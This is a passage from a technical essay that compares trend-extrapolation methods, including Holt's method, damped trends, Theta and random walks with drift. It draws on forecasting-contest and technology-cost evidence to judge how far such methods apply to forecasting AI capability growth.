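| Random walk with drift | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Damped trend, α = 0.5, γ = 0.1, d = 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 1.01 | 1.29 |
| Holt's method, α = 0.5, γ = 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.30 | 2.50 |

In the global trend, shocks fade and the series returns to its old path, whereas in the random walk with drift, they last and the series continues from its current level. Most surprises in AI probably have a mixture of temporary causes, such as measurement noise or an unusually early release, and lasting ones, such as a better training method. This mixture is the reason to use an α between 0 and 1.

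At long lead times, however, the growth rate matters more than whether a surprise fades or lasts. Whether a one-doubling surprise fades or lasts changes the forecast by at most one doubling, while Ben's growth-rate error of half a doubling a year in the earlier example added up to 2.5 doublings after five years. The value for Holt's method in the table is large for the same reason, since 2.0 of its 2.5 doublings come from the revision to growth and only 0.5 from the revision to the level.

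Choosing γ takes more care than choosing α. A forecaster can set α too high or too low and still make a reasonable five-year forecast, but a γ that lets the growth constant respond to noise can ruin it.

### Fitting to errors at the lead time of interest

Forecasters usually fit Holt's method by choosing the constants that best predict the next observation, which is a strange criterion for a five-year forecast. A year-long burst of fast growth helps to predict the next quarter, so one-step fitting favours constants that follow the burst closely, and the forecast then extends it for five years. The obvious alternative is to choose the constants that give the smallest errors at the forecast's lead time.

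Saligari and Snyder (1996), in *Trends, Lead Times and Forecasting*, a working paper from Monash University, built this idea into the model itself. In their adaptive trend model, the forecaster picks a lag k and predicts each observation from the level and growth rate of k periods earlier:

y(t) = L(t−k) + k·g(t−k) + e(t)

The updates are the same as in Holt's method, except that e(t) is now the error of a forecast made k periods ago, so k = 1 gives Holt's method. As k increases, the largest values of α and γ that keep the model stable shrink towards zero, and the model approaches a global trend. Intermediate values of k give trends that adapt slowly. For the velocity of money (the rate at which money changes hands), the estimate of α fell from 1.11 at k = 1 to 0.13 at k = 4.

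They tested the models on 14 annual US economic series that begin between 1860 and 1909 and end in 1988. They made forecasts for up to 18 years ahead, starting with the data up to 1961 and adding one year at a time. At a lead time of one year, Holt's method had the lowest median percentage error for 13 of the 14 series. At 18 years, it was best for five series, the global trend for another five and the adaptive trend for four. These are some of the median errors at 18 years:

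| Series | Holt's method | Best adaptive trend | Global trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real GNP | 15% | 10% | 3% |
| Velocity of money | 19% | 3% | 52% |
| S&P 500 share index | 39% | 7% | 61% |
| Money stock | 25% | 37% | 34% |
| Consumer prices | 54% | 57% | 71% |

Holt's method had the best one-step fit to past data for every series, including those it forecast poorly at long range. For the S&P 500, its one-step error variance was less than a third of that of the adaptive trend with k = 2, but its median error at 18 years was almost six times as large. A good one-step fit is therefore little help in choosing a model for long-range forecasts.

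The results are less clear on whether fitting at longer lead times solves the problem. Saligari and Snyder tried several values of k, and the count of four series uses whichever value worked best for the adaptive trend in hindsight. The most suitable values were mostly between 2 and 4, even for forecasts 18 years ahead, which suggests that most of the gain came from smoothing out short economic cycles, not from matching k to the lead time. Each series also had only ten 18-year forecasts, all of which included the years 1971 to 1979, so they are far from independent tests.

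Those years help explain why Holt's method did best for consumer prices and the money stock at every lead time. US inflation rose sharply in the 1970s, and a model that revised its growth rate could follow part of the change. For real GNP, whose long-run growth rate was steadier, revising the rate made the forecasts worse.

Forecasters of AI have much less data for this kind of fitting. Seven years of quarterly values contain only eight pairs of dates that are five years apart, and all eight periods overlap, so there are too few to estimate α and γ from five-year errors. It is more practical to fit them at a lead time of two to four quarters, then compare the five-year forecast with one in which γ is zero. If the two forecasts are several doublings apart, the result depends mainly on whether the latest change in growth will last, which can't be determined from the smoothing constants.

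## Forecasting contests on business and economic series

A forecasting contest is a hindcast on many series. The organisers hold back the last observations of each series, competitors forecast them from the earlier data, and the organisers compare the errors. Spyros Makridakis created the best-known contests, the M competitions, which mostly use data on companies, industries, national economies and populations.

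*The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods* (Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues, 1982) reported the results of the first of these contests, now called M1. The contest tested 24 methods on up to 1,001 series (181 annual, 203 quarterly and 617 monthly), with forecasts up to 6 years, 8 quarters or 18 months ahead. Errors varied far more between series than between methods. Extrapolating a trend helped most in annual data, where Holt's method ranked significantly higher than simple exponential smoothing, which assumes no growth. In monthly data, Holt's method ranked slightly lower than simple exponential smoothing.

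They also refitted Holt's method separately for each lead time, instead of only to one-step errors, and found no significant difference in accuracy. This is further reason to doubt that fitting at the lead time of interest helps much.

### Global and local trends on 51 series

M1 did not include a global trend with autoregressive errors. Inder and Snyder filled the gap using the 51 non-seasonal series in M1's smaller sample of 111. Of these, 20 were annual, 14 quarterly and 17 monthly. For each lead time, they took the median of the absolute percentage errors across the series:

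| Lead time in periods | Number of series | Plain global trend | Global trend with autoregressive errors | Holt's method | Constant-growth local trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 8.5% | 3.3% | 3.6% | 2.9% |
| 2 | 51 | 9.1% | 4.7% | 4.1% | 4.8% |
| 3 | 51 | 10.7% | 7.4% | 6.1% | 6.8% |
| 4 | 51 | 13.5% | 9.1% | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| 5 | 51 | 17.9% | 13.0% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| 6 | 51 | 17.5% | 11.0% | 8.0% | 8.6% |
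| 8 | 31 | 19.0% | 12.7% | 15.7% | 11.6% |
| 12 | 17 | 14.2% | 7.7% | 12.8% | 13.7% |
| 15 | 17 | 13.8% | 12.7% | 20.4% | 21.1% |
| 18 | 17 | 19.8% | 21.2% | 24.4% | 25.1% |

A period is a year, a quarter or a month, depending on the series, so the row for six periods combines forecasts made six years, six quarters and six months ahead. The last three rows contain only monthly series. The plain global trend was competitive only at the longest lead times.

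Inder and Snyder also counted how often each model came closer to the outcome. These are some of their results for the two models that treat growth as constant:

| Series and lead time | Global trend with autoregressive errors closer | Constant-growth local trend closer | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual, 1 year | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| Annual, 6 years | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Quarterly, 3 quarters | 7% | 93% | 0% |
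| Quarterly, 8 quarters | 29% | 71% | 0% |
| Monthly, 6 months | 41% | 59% | 0% |
| Monthly, 12 to 18 months | 53% | 47% | 0% |

The local trend did clearly better on annual and quarterly data, while the global trend had much smaller median errors at 12 and 15 months. Both results are uncertain, because the samples are small and Inder and Snyder report no significance tests. At six years, the local trend was more accurate on 13 annual series and less accurate on 4. If the models were equally good and the series independent, a result at least this lopsided would occur about 5% of the time. The same calculation gives 18% for the local trend's 10-to-4 lead at eight quarters. Economic series also share recessions and price shocks, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent series would.

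The evidence at 12 to 18 months is weaker still. One model was more accurate on nine of the 17 monthly series and the other on eight, yet their median errors at 12 months were 7.7% and 13.7%. Inder and Snyder suggest that the local trend was occasionally very far off, perhaps because it extended a phase of the business cycle. But a few very large errors can't explain the gap, because the median doesn't depend on their size. With 17 series, the median is the ninth-largest error, and it can move a lot when one or two series change rank.

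The software also affects accuracy. M1's version of Holt's method had a median error of 14.3% on the same series at 15 months, compared with 20.4% for Inder and Snyder's version. Inder and Snyder could not explain the difference, which is almost as large as the gap between their global and local trends at that lead time.

The annual series are the most relevant to long-range forecasting. At a six-year horizon, Holt's method had a median error of 7.5% on these series, about half the 15.5% for the global trend with autoregressive errors. Inder and Snyder give no separate medians for the constant-growth local trend.

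### Whether levels shift more often than growth rates

Inder and Snyder conclude that levels shift more often than growth rates, which implies that many series have no stable long-run trend to return to. A larger test supports the part about levels. In *A Comparison of Linear and Nonlinear Univariate Models for Forecasting Macroeconomic Time Series*, Stock and Watson forecast 215 monthly US series up to 12 months ahead, using only the data available at each date. For most series, the forecasts covered 1973 to 1996.

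In forecasts 12 months ahead, an autoregression around a fitted time trend had a mean squared error 26% larger, on average across the series, than a simple autoregression without a time trend. An autoregression in changes with a constant drift, which lets level shifts persist, had an error 1% smaller than the simple autoregression. However, the series include interest rates and unemployment, which have no obvious trend.

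A series can have a stable trend even if a global trend forecasts it poorly. Inder and Snyder estimated φ by maximum likelihood, which tends to underestimate it in short series, so their forecasts may have returned to the trend line too quickly. Inder and Snyder also don't mention taking logarithms. Steady percentage growth curves upward in the original units, so a straight line fitted to it ends up below the latest data. A local trend can follow the curve, which gives it an advantage that would disappear on a log scale.

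In *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*, Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019) regressed the logarithm of each series in the fourth contest, M4, on its previous value. The coefficients clustered near 1, which they read as very high persistence. But the regression had no time trend, and a series that stays close to a steadily rising line would also give a coefficient near 1, so the result can't show whether deviations from a trend fade.

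The part about growth rates is harder to defend as a description of the data. Gardner and McKenzie (2011) fitted models to 3,003 series, using two choices of starting values. The best-fitting model had constant, undamped growth in only 5% of the series with one choice and 28% with the other. It damped the growth in 84% and 70% of the series, respectively. In about a quarter of the series, it described an early trend that gradually died out.

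Keeping the growth rate fixed gives better forecasts than updating it. In Stock and Watson's test, a version of Holt's method had an error 26% above the benchmark at 12 months, no better than the autoregression around a time trend. Inder and Snyder's results are more even. When their two local trends gave different forecasts, Holt's method was the more accurate one somewhat more often at two to six periods, and the two did equally well from 12 months on. Growth rates in these series probably change, but the changes are hard to estimate in time to improve a forecast.

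### Damped trends on 1,001 series

Gardner and McKenzie tested their damped trend in 1985 on all 1,001 series from M1. They fitted it and Holt's method in the same way, with these absolute percentage errors:

| Lead time in periods | Mean error, damped trend | Mean error, Holt's method | Median error, damped trend | Median error, Holt's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3% | 8.7% | 4.2% | 4.5% |
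| 2 | 10.8% | 10.9% | 5.3% | 5.5% |
| 4 | 13.0% | 14.1% | 7.2% | 6.9% |
| 6 | 17.9% | 19.7% | 9.3% | 9.1% |
| 8 | 17.7% | 20.0% | 9.0% | 9.5% |
| 12 | 16.7% | 19.9% | 9.3% | 10.2% |
| 15 | 21.0% | 23.5% | 11.6% | 13.2% |
| 18 | 21.7% | 24.8% | 11.9% | 13.0% |

Damping reduced the mean error more than the median error. At 12 periods, the mean was 16% lower and the median 9% lower, so avoiding large misses accounted for much of the benefit. Some of the benefit may also come from the scoring, since percentage errors favour low forecasts and damping lowers the forecast of any rising series.

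The benefit of damping also depended on the type of data. In the smaller sample of 111 series, most annual series had a strong trend. The fitting procedure damped only about 20% of them, and accuracy was about the same as with Holt's method. Quarterly and monthly trends were much more erratic, so the procedure damped more than 70% of those series, and accuracy improved. Damping helped most at the longest lead times in the table, 12 to 18 months, which include no annual data.

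FORSYS, a commercial forecasting system by Lewandowski, damped the trend in every series, more heavily in noisier ones. It had lower median errors than the damped trend beyond eight periods, but higher mean errors up to 15 periods. Gardner and McKenzie explain that its long-range forecasts ran well below the data when a series had a strong trend.

Starting values made more difference than damping. The M1 version of Holt's method had a mean error of 48.3% at 18 months, nearly twice the 24.8% of Gardner and McKenzie's version. The M1 version calculated starting values by running the method backwards from the end of each series, which often produced negative initial forecasts and distorted the fit. Gardner and McKenzie used a regression line instead. Contest results therefore depend on how a method is implemented as well as on the method itself.

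### The Theta method in M3 and M4

*The M3-Competition* (Makridakis and Hibon, 2000) describes a larger contest with 24 methods. The International Institute of Forecasters lists the contest's 3,003 series as 645 annual, 756 quarterly, 1,428 monthly and 174 other series. According to the University of Nicosia's *M3 competition*, the organisers reached much the same conclusions as in the earlier contests.

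The most accurate method in M3 was the Theta method. It has four steps:

1. Fit a straight line to the whole series by least squares, with slope b.
2. Subtract a line with half that slope from the data.
3. Forecast what is left by simple exponential smoothing, which extends the latest smoothed level as a flat line.
4. Add the half-slope line back.

The forecast for h periods ahead is then

L(n) + h · b/2

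where L(n) is the latest level. On M3's annual series, at lead times of one to six years, Theta's average error was about 17%.

M3 scored forecasts mainly by symmetric percentage error, which divides the miss by the average of the forecast and the outcome. If the outcome is 100, forecasts of 200 and 50 both have an error of 67%. Ordinary percentage errors favor low forecasts, but that bias can't explain Theta's success under the symmetric measure. It also can't explain the success of the damped trend, for which Makridakis and Hibon reported an average error of 13.6% across all series and lead times.

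A simple calculation shows when half the slope would be the right amount to keep. Suppose the true growth rate is g and the forecaster's estimate has a standard error of s. If the forecaster multiplies the estimate by a fraction k, the expected squared error in growth is

(1 − k)² · g² + k² · s²

The first term is the cost of shrinking the estimate, and the second is the remaining noise. The best fraction is

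k = g² / (g² + s²)

which is one half when the standard error is as large as the growth rate itself. This can easily happen with business data. For sales that grow by 2% a year, with independent yearly surprises of 8%, 15 annual observations give a standard error of 8/√14 = 2.1 percentage points. The best fraction is then 0.47.

*The M4 Competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) compared 61 methods on 100,000 series, many more than M3. Castle and colleagues, who competed in M4, drew several general rules from their own work and the results of both contests. The first was to damp trends and growth rates. They also replaced Theta's fitted slope with half the average change per period, plus a correction for the latest forecast error, and described this simpler method as effective. They preferred logarithms, which their selection rule chose for about 97% of the annual series.

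M4's rankings are less certain than you might expect from its size. Castle and colleagues made one-year-ahead forecasts from 12 successive starting points and found that the methods' ranking could change from one to the next. The results varied about as much for M4's 23,000 annual series as for M3's 645. One likely reason is that economic shocks hit many series together, so adding more series from the same years doesn't average them out.

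### Averaging forecasts

Averaging the forecasts of several methods has the most consistent support. It works because the methods' errors partly cancel. If two forecasts each have error variance s² and their errors have correlation r, the variance of their average is

s² · (1 + r) / 2

With a correlation of 0.5, averaging reduces the variance by a quarter. With a correlation of 1, it gains nothing.

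Makridakis and colleagues found in M1 that a simple average of a few methods was more accurate than the individual methods in it. In M4, an average of three simple statistical methods beat all six entries that used only machine learning, according to SAS's *M4 forecasting competition results and commentary* (2020). Castle and colleagues also recommend averaging, provided the forecaster first excludes methods that can go badly wrong.

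Stock and Watson tested how to weight the average. They combined 49 methods in several ways and compared mean squared errors with the same benchmark as before. These are the averages across series at a lead time of 12 months:

| Way of combining the forecasts | Error relative to the benchmark |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.87 |
| Weights inversely proportional to past squared error | 0.87 |
| Weights strongly favouring the best methods of the last five years | 0.97 |
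| Only the single model with the best record so far | 1.14 |

Relying heavily on past accuracy made the forecasts worse. A forecaster who always used the model with the best record did worse than the benchmark, while one who ignored the records and averaged the forecasts from all the models did 13% better. Past accuracy at a lead time of a year is a noisy guide because five years of monthly forecasts contain only about five one-year periods that don't overlap.

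For a series that grows exponentially, the forecaster should average on the log scale. METR's three growth rates from January 2026 imply about 9, 14 and 21 doublings over five years, which average 14.7 doublings. Averaging the growth multiples (600, 16,000 and 1.6 million) instead gives about 540,000, or 19 doublings, because the highest forecast outweighs the others. The errors of the three forecasts are strongly correlated, since the same recent models appear in every estimation window and all three forecasts assume steady growth. Averaging the forecasts would therefore not help much if growth slowed.

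### How far the results apply to AI

Errors in the growth rate matter much less in the contests than in AI forecasts. A series that grows by 3% a year rises by 19% in six years. A forecaster who wrongly halves the growth rate predicts a rise of 9%, so the predicted final level is only 8% too low. If AI time horizons double twice a year, the same mistake makes a five-year forecast too low by a factor of 32. The contests therefore mostly reward an accurate starting level and caution about noise.

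There is little reason to halve the slope, as Theta does, when growth is fast compared with the noise. Suppose a time horizon grows by two doublings a year, with independent yearly shocks that have a standard deviation of one doubling. Seven years of data give a standard error of 1/√7 = 0.38 doublings a year, and the best fraction of the estimated slope to keep is 0.97. This calculation assumes a constant growth rate, so it doesn't rule out a slowdown, but a forecaster needs some other reason to expect one, such as limits on computing power or money. The success of damping in business data isn't such a reason, because it came mainly from erratic quarterly and monthly series. AI series look more like the strongly trending annual series, where damping made little difference, and FORSYS shows the danger of damping those by default.

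Business cycles also make the series in these contests different from AI capability series. Sales that rise quickly in a boom often fall in the recession that follows, so forecasts do better if they expect recent growth to fade. AI investment may have booms and slumps too, but a slump can't make a frontier series fall.

The short length of AI series is less of an obstacle. Some annual series in M4 had only 13 observations, and competitors had to forecast them six years ahead. But the contests measure average accuracy over many series, and someone forecasting AI has only a few closely related ones. In M1, the choice of method explained little of the variation in error across series, so even the method with the best average accuracy could do badly on a single series. Many differences between methods in the contests are also too small to matter for AI. Median errors of 7.5% and 15.5% at six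 years are about 0.1 and 0.2 doublings, far less than the uncertainty in METR's estimate for a single model.

The contest findings that apply best to AI capability are those that don't depend on slow growth. They support treating changes in level as persistent, revising the growth rate slowly, and averaging several reasonable methods with equal weights. Even these practices need some care with a quarterly frontier series because, unlike most contest series, it stays flat between record-setting results.

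Holt's method treats each quarter without a new record as a sign of slower growth. With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.1, two such quarters lower an estimated growth rate of 0.50 doublings a quarter to 0.38, which reduces projected growth over the next five years by 2.4 doublings. If the next model is then exactly on the old trend, the estimate recovers only to 0.46.

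## How forecast error grows with lead time in technology data

Business series mostly grow by a few percent a year, so forecasting contests that use them provide little evidence about how errors build up when growth is fast. Technology cost records are a closer match to AI. The cost of a transistor fell by an average of 39% a year for almost four decades. Researchers have used dozens of such records to test a formula for how quickly forecast errors grow with lead time.

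### How surprises accumulate in each model

If the forecaster knows the growth rate and every other parameter exactly, only future surprises cause errors. Each period's surprise has standard deviation σ, and the trend models differ in how much of each surprise remains at the target date.

The earlier formulas give a variance that never exceeds σ²/(1 − φ²) for a global trend with autoregressive errors, and one of σ²·h for a random walk with drift. In Holt's method, a surprise that arrives j periods before the target date moves the outcome by α + γ·j times its own size, so the variance is

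σ² · [1 + (α + γ)² + (α + 2γ)² + … + (α + (h−1)·γ)²]

The squares of the whole numbers up to h add up to about h³/3, so at long lead times this variance grows roughly with the cube of lead time. With the same quarterly constants as in the earlier examples, the variances in multiples of σ² are:

| Lead time | Global trend, φ = 0.8 | Random walk with drift | Holt's method, α = 0.5, γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
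| 1 quarter | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 year | 2.3 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 2 years | 2.7 | 8 | 7.0 |
| 5 years | 2.8 | 20 | 49 |
| 10 years | 2.8 | 40 | 294 |

Holt's method adds only half of each forecast error to its estimate of the level, so for the first two years its forecast band is narrower than the random walk's. After ten years, though, its typical error (the square root of the variance) is 17σ, compared with 6σ for the random walk and less than 2σ for the global trend.

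In practice, the forecaster has to estimate the growth rate. An estimate with a standard error of s per period adds s²·h² to the variance in all three models. This term starts small but eventually exceeds both the bounded variance of the global trend and the linear variance of the random walk.

The size of s also depends on the model. With 21 observations, the average change in a random walk has a variance of σ²/20, or 0.05σ². The least-squares slope of a global trend with independent errors has a variance of only 0.0013σ². A forecaster who wrongly assumes independent errors around a line therefore gets a band that is too narrow, because it leaves out the build-up of future surprises and greatly understates the uncertainty in the slope.

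### A formula for the random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out the error for a random walk with drift whose growth rate g the forecaster estimates as ĝ, the average of the last m yearly changes. Starting from the latest value y(n), the outcome and the forecast are

outcome = y(n) + g·h + (the next h surprises)

forecast = y(n) + ĝ·h

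Subtracting one from the other gives

error = (g − ĝ)·h + (the next h surprises)

The average of m changes has a variance of σ²/m, so error in the estimated growth rate contributes σ²·h²/m to the variance of a forecast h steps ahead. Future surprises contribute σ²·h. The growth-rate error depends only on past surprises, which are independent of future ones, so the total variance is σ²·(h + h²/m). The two contributions are equal when h = m, and the growth-rate error is the larger one when a forecast reaches further ahead than the length of its estimation window.

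The forecaster doesn't know σ, the yearly volatility, and has to estimate it from the same m changes. Dividing the error by this estimate, σ̂, allows a comparison between technologies with very different volatilities. It also raises the average squared result, because an estimate that happens to be too low inflates the ratio by more than an equally large overestimate reduces it. With normally distributed surprises and m above 3, the correction is (m − 1)/(m − 3), and the normalized squared error is

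expected (error/σ̂)² = (m − 1)/(m − 3) · (h + h²/m)

For a forecast five years ahead with m = 5, this is 2 × (5 + 5) = 20, so the typical error is √20, or about 4.5 times the yearly volatility. With m = 20 it is 1.12 × (5 + 1.25) = 7.0, and the typical error is 2.6 times the volatility. The transistor's volatility is 0.24 in natural logarithms, so these errors amount to factors of e^(4.5 × 0.24) = 2.9 and e^(2.6 × 0.24) = 1.9. At other lead times, the formula gives:

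| Lead time | Error in multiples of volatility, m = 5 | As a factor at volatility 0.24 | Error in multiples of volatility, m = 20 | As a factor at volatility 0.24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 5 years | 4.5 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| 10 years | 7.7 | 6.4 | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| 20 years | 14.1 | 30 | 6.7 | 5.0 |

Part of the difference between the two windows comes from uncertainty about volatility. If a forecaster knew the volatility was 0.24, the typical five-year error with m = 5 would be a factor of 2.1 instead of 2.9. For comparison, the trend cuts the cost of a transistor by a factor of 12 in five years.

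### Hindcasts on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula mainly on the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database, which has yearly costs or prices for products ranging from beer to computer memory. From 66 series, they kept the 53 with a statistically significant improvement, many of which have only 10 to 20 observations. For each series, they started from every possible year, estimated growth and volatility from the last five changes, and forecast every later year. This gave 6,391 forecasts with lead times of up to 20 years. Farmer and Lafond compared the results with simulated datasets of the same size and structure because the forecasts overlap heavily.

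The errors grew with lead time in the way the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large. Farmer and Lafond explain the gap by correlation between successive changes. A year of unusually fast improvement tends to come before another one, and the surprises then partly reinforce each other instead of cancelling. In their corrected model, each year's change includes a share θ of the previous year's surprise:

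y(t) − y(t−1) = g + v(t) + θ·v(t−1)

With long windows and lead times, this multiplies the expected squared error by about (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²). The value θ = 0.63 was chosen because it best reproduced the observed errors, and it makes the multiplier 1.9. Because θ was fitted to the errors, their overall size no longer tested the model, but the pattern across lead times still did, and a single value of θ fitted all 20 lead times. Errors one and two years ahead were somewhat larger than predicted, though within the range expected from chance. The distribution of the errors also matched the prediction.

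When they estimated θ from the individual series instead, the average was only 0.25, which is too low to explain the errors. They note that such short series give poor estimates of θ. Some growth rates may also have changed, which would make the errors larger than a constant-growth model predicts. Whatever the cause, a forecaster can use the correction to widen the band. For the transistor with m = 20, it raises the typical five-year error from a factor of 1.9 to 2.3.

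The correction has more effect on the estimated chance of an unusual outcome. Farmer and Lafond forecast the price of solar modules from 2013 to 2030, using 33 yearly changes with an average fall of about 10% and a volatility of 0.15. They estimated about a 5% chance that modules would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013, whereas the formula without the correction gives about 1%. Using the correlation to adjust the central forecast reduced errors by only a few percent, even one year ahead.

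The forecasts had no clear bias up to 11 years ahead. At longer lead times, costs fell slightly more slowly than the forecasts implied, but few series are long enough to test this.

Longer estimation windows gave smaller errors. Farmer and Lafond tried windows of m = 4 to m = 16 changes, and the normalized error fell about as much as expected if growth rates were constant. They conclude that the longest window is best. However, the normalized error exaggerates the benefit, because a longer window also improves the estimate of volatility. At a lead time of ten years, the formula without the θ correction implies that the normalized error falls from 10.2 to 4.3 between m = 4 and m = 16, but the error before normalization falls by only about a third. The longer windows also leave out the shorter series, so the windows aren't compared on the same technologies.

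The evidence against a fixed trend line is weaker. Farmer and Lafond state that the random walk was more accurate on average, especially at short lead times, but they give no figures for the comparison. They compare it with the method Nagy, Farmer and colleagues used in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), which fitted lines by least squares to all the data before each forecast date. Nagy and colleagues also considered starting from the last observation, but reported that their fitted lines had more stable errors. Both claims could be true, since a method can be more accurate on average and still have less stable errors.

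Solar power shows how a fixed trend line can help. The cost of solar electricity had risen above its trend in the years before 2009, when Nagy and colleagues' data end. Their line therefore forecast a sharp fall within a year, while a random walk would have carried the full excess forward. Industry experts also expected the rise to be temporary. Farmer and Lafond, with data up to 2013, describe the high costs of the years before 2009 as a large deviation from the trend line.

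### Moore's law and Wright's law

As general forecasting rules, Moore's law and Wright's law use different variables to predict cost. Under Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. Under Wright's law, which comes from a 1936 study of aircraft, it falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles:

Moore: log(cost) = a − b·t

Wright: log(cost) = a − w·log(cumulative production)

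Nagy and colleagues compared these and four other rules on 62 technologies with 10 to 39 years of data. One rule, which used both time and cumulative production, fitted past data well but forecast so poorly that they dropped it. They analysed 37,745 forecast errors from the other five. The square root of the error, measured in base-10 logarithms, started at about 0.17 and rose by about 0.025 a year. On this trend, forecasts are typically off by a factor of 1.2 after 5 years, 1.5 after 10 and 2.8 after 20.

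Wright's law forecast best, but Moore's law came close. Forecast error varied about ten times as much between technologies as between forecasting rules.

The two rules perform alike because production also tends to grow exponentially. If cumulative production grows at a steady rate r and cost falls at a steady rate b, then Wright's law holds with w = b/r, and cost data alone can't distinguish between the rules. Sahal pointed this out in 1979, and Nagy and colleagues found that the relation held closely across their data.

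Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, extended the error formula to Wright's law and tested it on 51 technologies. If x is the yearly growth of cumulative production in logarithms, the error variance without correlation between surprises is

σ² · [h + (sum of future x)² / (sum of past x²)]

With constant growth, the second term is again h²/m, so Wright's law has the same forecast error formula as Moore's law. More variation in past growth would make the estimate of w more precise, but the growth of cumulative production varies little because adding up many years of output smooths out fluctuations. According to one approximation, if production grows by about 10% a year, the growth of cumulative production is only about 22% as volatile as the growth of production.

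In these hindcasts, Wright's law was only slightly more accurate than Moore's, even though Lafond and colleagues gave it the actual future production figures, which a real forecaster would also have to predict. For solar modules, the two rules implied almost identical rates of decline, 0.1209 and 0.1213 a year in log terms.

AI forecasters face a similar choice between extrapolating capability over time and extrapolating it from an input such as training compute. The two forecasts will be hard to tell apart while compute grows steadily. They would differ if compute growth slowed, which Ho and colleagues mention as one way their straight-line forecast of capability could fail. A forecast based on compute could account for the slowdown if the forecaster predicted it and if extra compute causes the gains in capability.

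### Technologies missing from the data

The most serious objection to the hindcasts is that Farmer and Lafond selected technologies using data that a forecaster at the time couldn't have had. They kept only the series that had improved significantly, and they judged this from the whole of each series, including the years they then forecast. If a product became cheaper for ten years and then more expensive for ten, its average change could be close to zero and the test would exclude it. The results would then omit the worst forecast failures.

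The 13 excluded series include nuclear electricity, crude oil, gas pipelines and US corn. Many of them probably never had a trend that anyone would have extended, and the logarithm of the cost of nuclear electricity rose by an average of 0.13 a year. The exclusions therefore don't all conceal failed forecasts, but a fairer test would have selected technologies using only the data from before each forecast date.

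Farmer and Lafond's results were stable when they removed a random half of the technologies. This shows that no small group of series drives the results, but it can't correct for how the technologies were selected, because every random half comes from the same 53 series.

The database was already selective before this step. It consists largely of series that other researchers had published as examples of learning or falling costs, and Lafond and colleagues warn of a strong sample bias. Almost three-quarters of the 53 technologies are chemicals and metals. Many of the chemical series come from a book published in 1972, so they end before the oil-price shocks of the 1970s, which raised the cost of the chemicals' raw materials. The error formula is therefore best read as describing technologies that kept improving. A forecaster should add some probability that the trend ends, which can't be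 estimated from these data.

### Faster progress and higher volatility

Technologies that improve faster are also more volatile. Farmer and Lafond fitted both a straight line and a power law to the relation. With b for the yearly rate of improvement in natural logarithms, the fits were

volatility = 0.02 + 0.76·b

volatility = 0.51·b^0.72

A linear fit explained 87% of the variation in volatility, and a power law, fitted on log scales, explained 73%. They had no theoretical reason to expect the relation, but one of their suggestions is that investment in technology involves a trade-off between risk and return.

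The selection of technologies probably makes this result look stronger. Technologies that improve slowly but have high volatility seldom pass a test for significant improvement, so most are missing from the sample. Milk and corn both improved at a rate of about 0.02 a year, but corn was excluded because its volatility was 0.17, compared with 0.02 for milk. The fast end of the relation depends on five technologies: transistors, computer memory, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing. All the others improved by 0.12 a year or less.

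DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving of these technologies, improved by 0.84 a year in natural logarithms, and AI training compute has grown faster. Sarma and colleagues report that the training compute of frontier models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, and fivefold growth is 1.61 a year on the same scale. At that rate, the linear fit gives a volatility of 1.24 and the power law gives 0.71. For a five-year forecast based on 15 yearly changes, the typical error would be a factor of 25 with the linear fit and 6 with the power law, compared with projected growth of about 3,000-fold.

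These errors look less dramatic when expressed in years. Dividing them by the growth rate gives an error of about two years for the line and one year for the power law. The same calculation gives 1.2 years for transistors and almost four years for solar modules, which improve much more slowly. Higher volatility therefore doesn't make a milestone harder to date if growth is proportionally faster.

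Training compute also differs from the costs in these tests because it depends on how much developers buy and use, which makes it more like production than unit cost. In exploratory work, Farmer and Lafond found that production seemed more likely than cost to depart systematically from exponential growth. They note that wind power's growth changed sharply around 1988, and that a forecast of nuclear power based on its production up to 1980 would have been far too optimistic.

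For any AI series with enough data, it is better to estimate volatility from the series itself than from other technologies. But seven years of time horizons contain only six yearly changes, so the estimate has an error of about a third. The relation can still provide a rough check on whether METR's growth rates differ by more than chance. METR's doubling times from January 2026 imply 1.86 doublings a year since 2019 and 4.12 since 2024, a gap of 2.26. At the slower rate, the line gives a volatility of 1.44 doublings a year and the power law gives 0.88. If growth were constant, the difference between estimates from the last two years and from all seven would have a standard deviation of about 0.6 times the volatility. The gap is therefore 2.6 standard deviations with the line and 4.3 with the power law. Some of the gap may come from choosing the shorter window's starting date after seeing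 the data, but a constant growth rate looks unlikely on either fit.

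## Forecasting when the growth rate changes

A structural break is a lasting change in the level or growth rate of a series. Changes in growth rate matter most for long-range forecasts because their effect accumulates over time. In *Unpredictability and the Foundations of Economic Forecasting*, Hendry (2005) considers breaks a bigger problem for forecasters than limited information. The growth rates in METR's series differ by more than a constant rate would readily explain, so anyone extending the series has to decide how much of the older data still applies.

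### How each model responds to a break

Suppose a series grows by 0.5 doublings a quarter for five years and by 1 doubling a quarter after that. The table gives the growth rate each model would estimate one and two years after the change if there were no noise. The last column gives the standard error of the estimate after seven years of data if random quarterly shocks have a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings and permanently shift the series.

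| Model | Estimated growth after 1 year | Estimated growth after 2 years | Standard error from noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global trend | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Random walk with drift, all data | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| Random walk with drift, last 8 quarters | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Holt's method, α = 0.5, γ = 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.16 |

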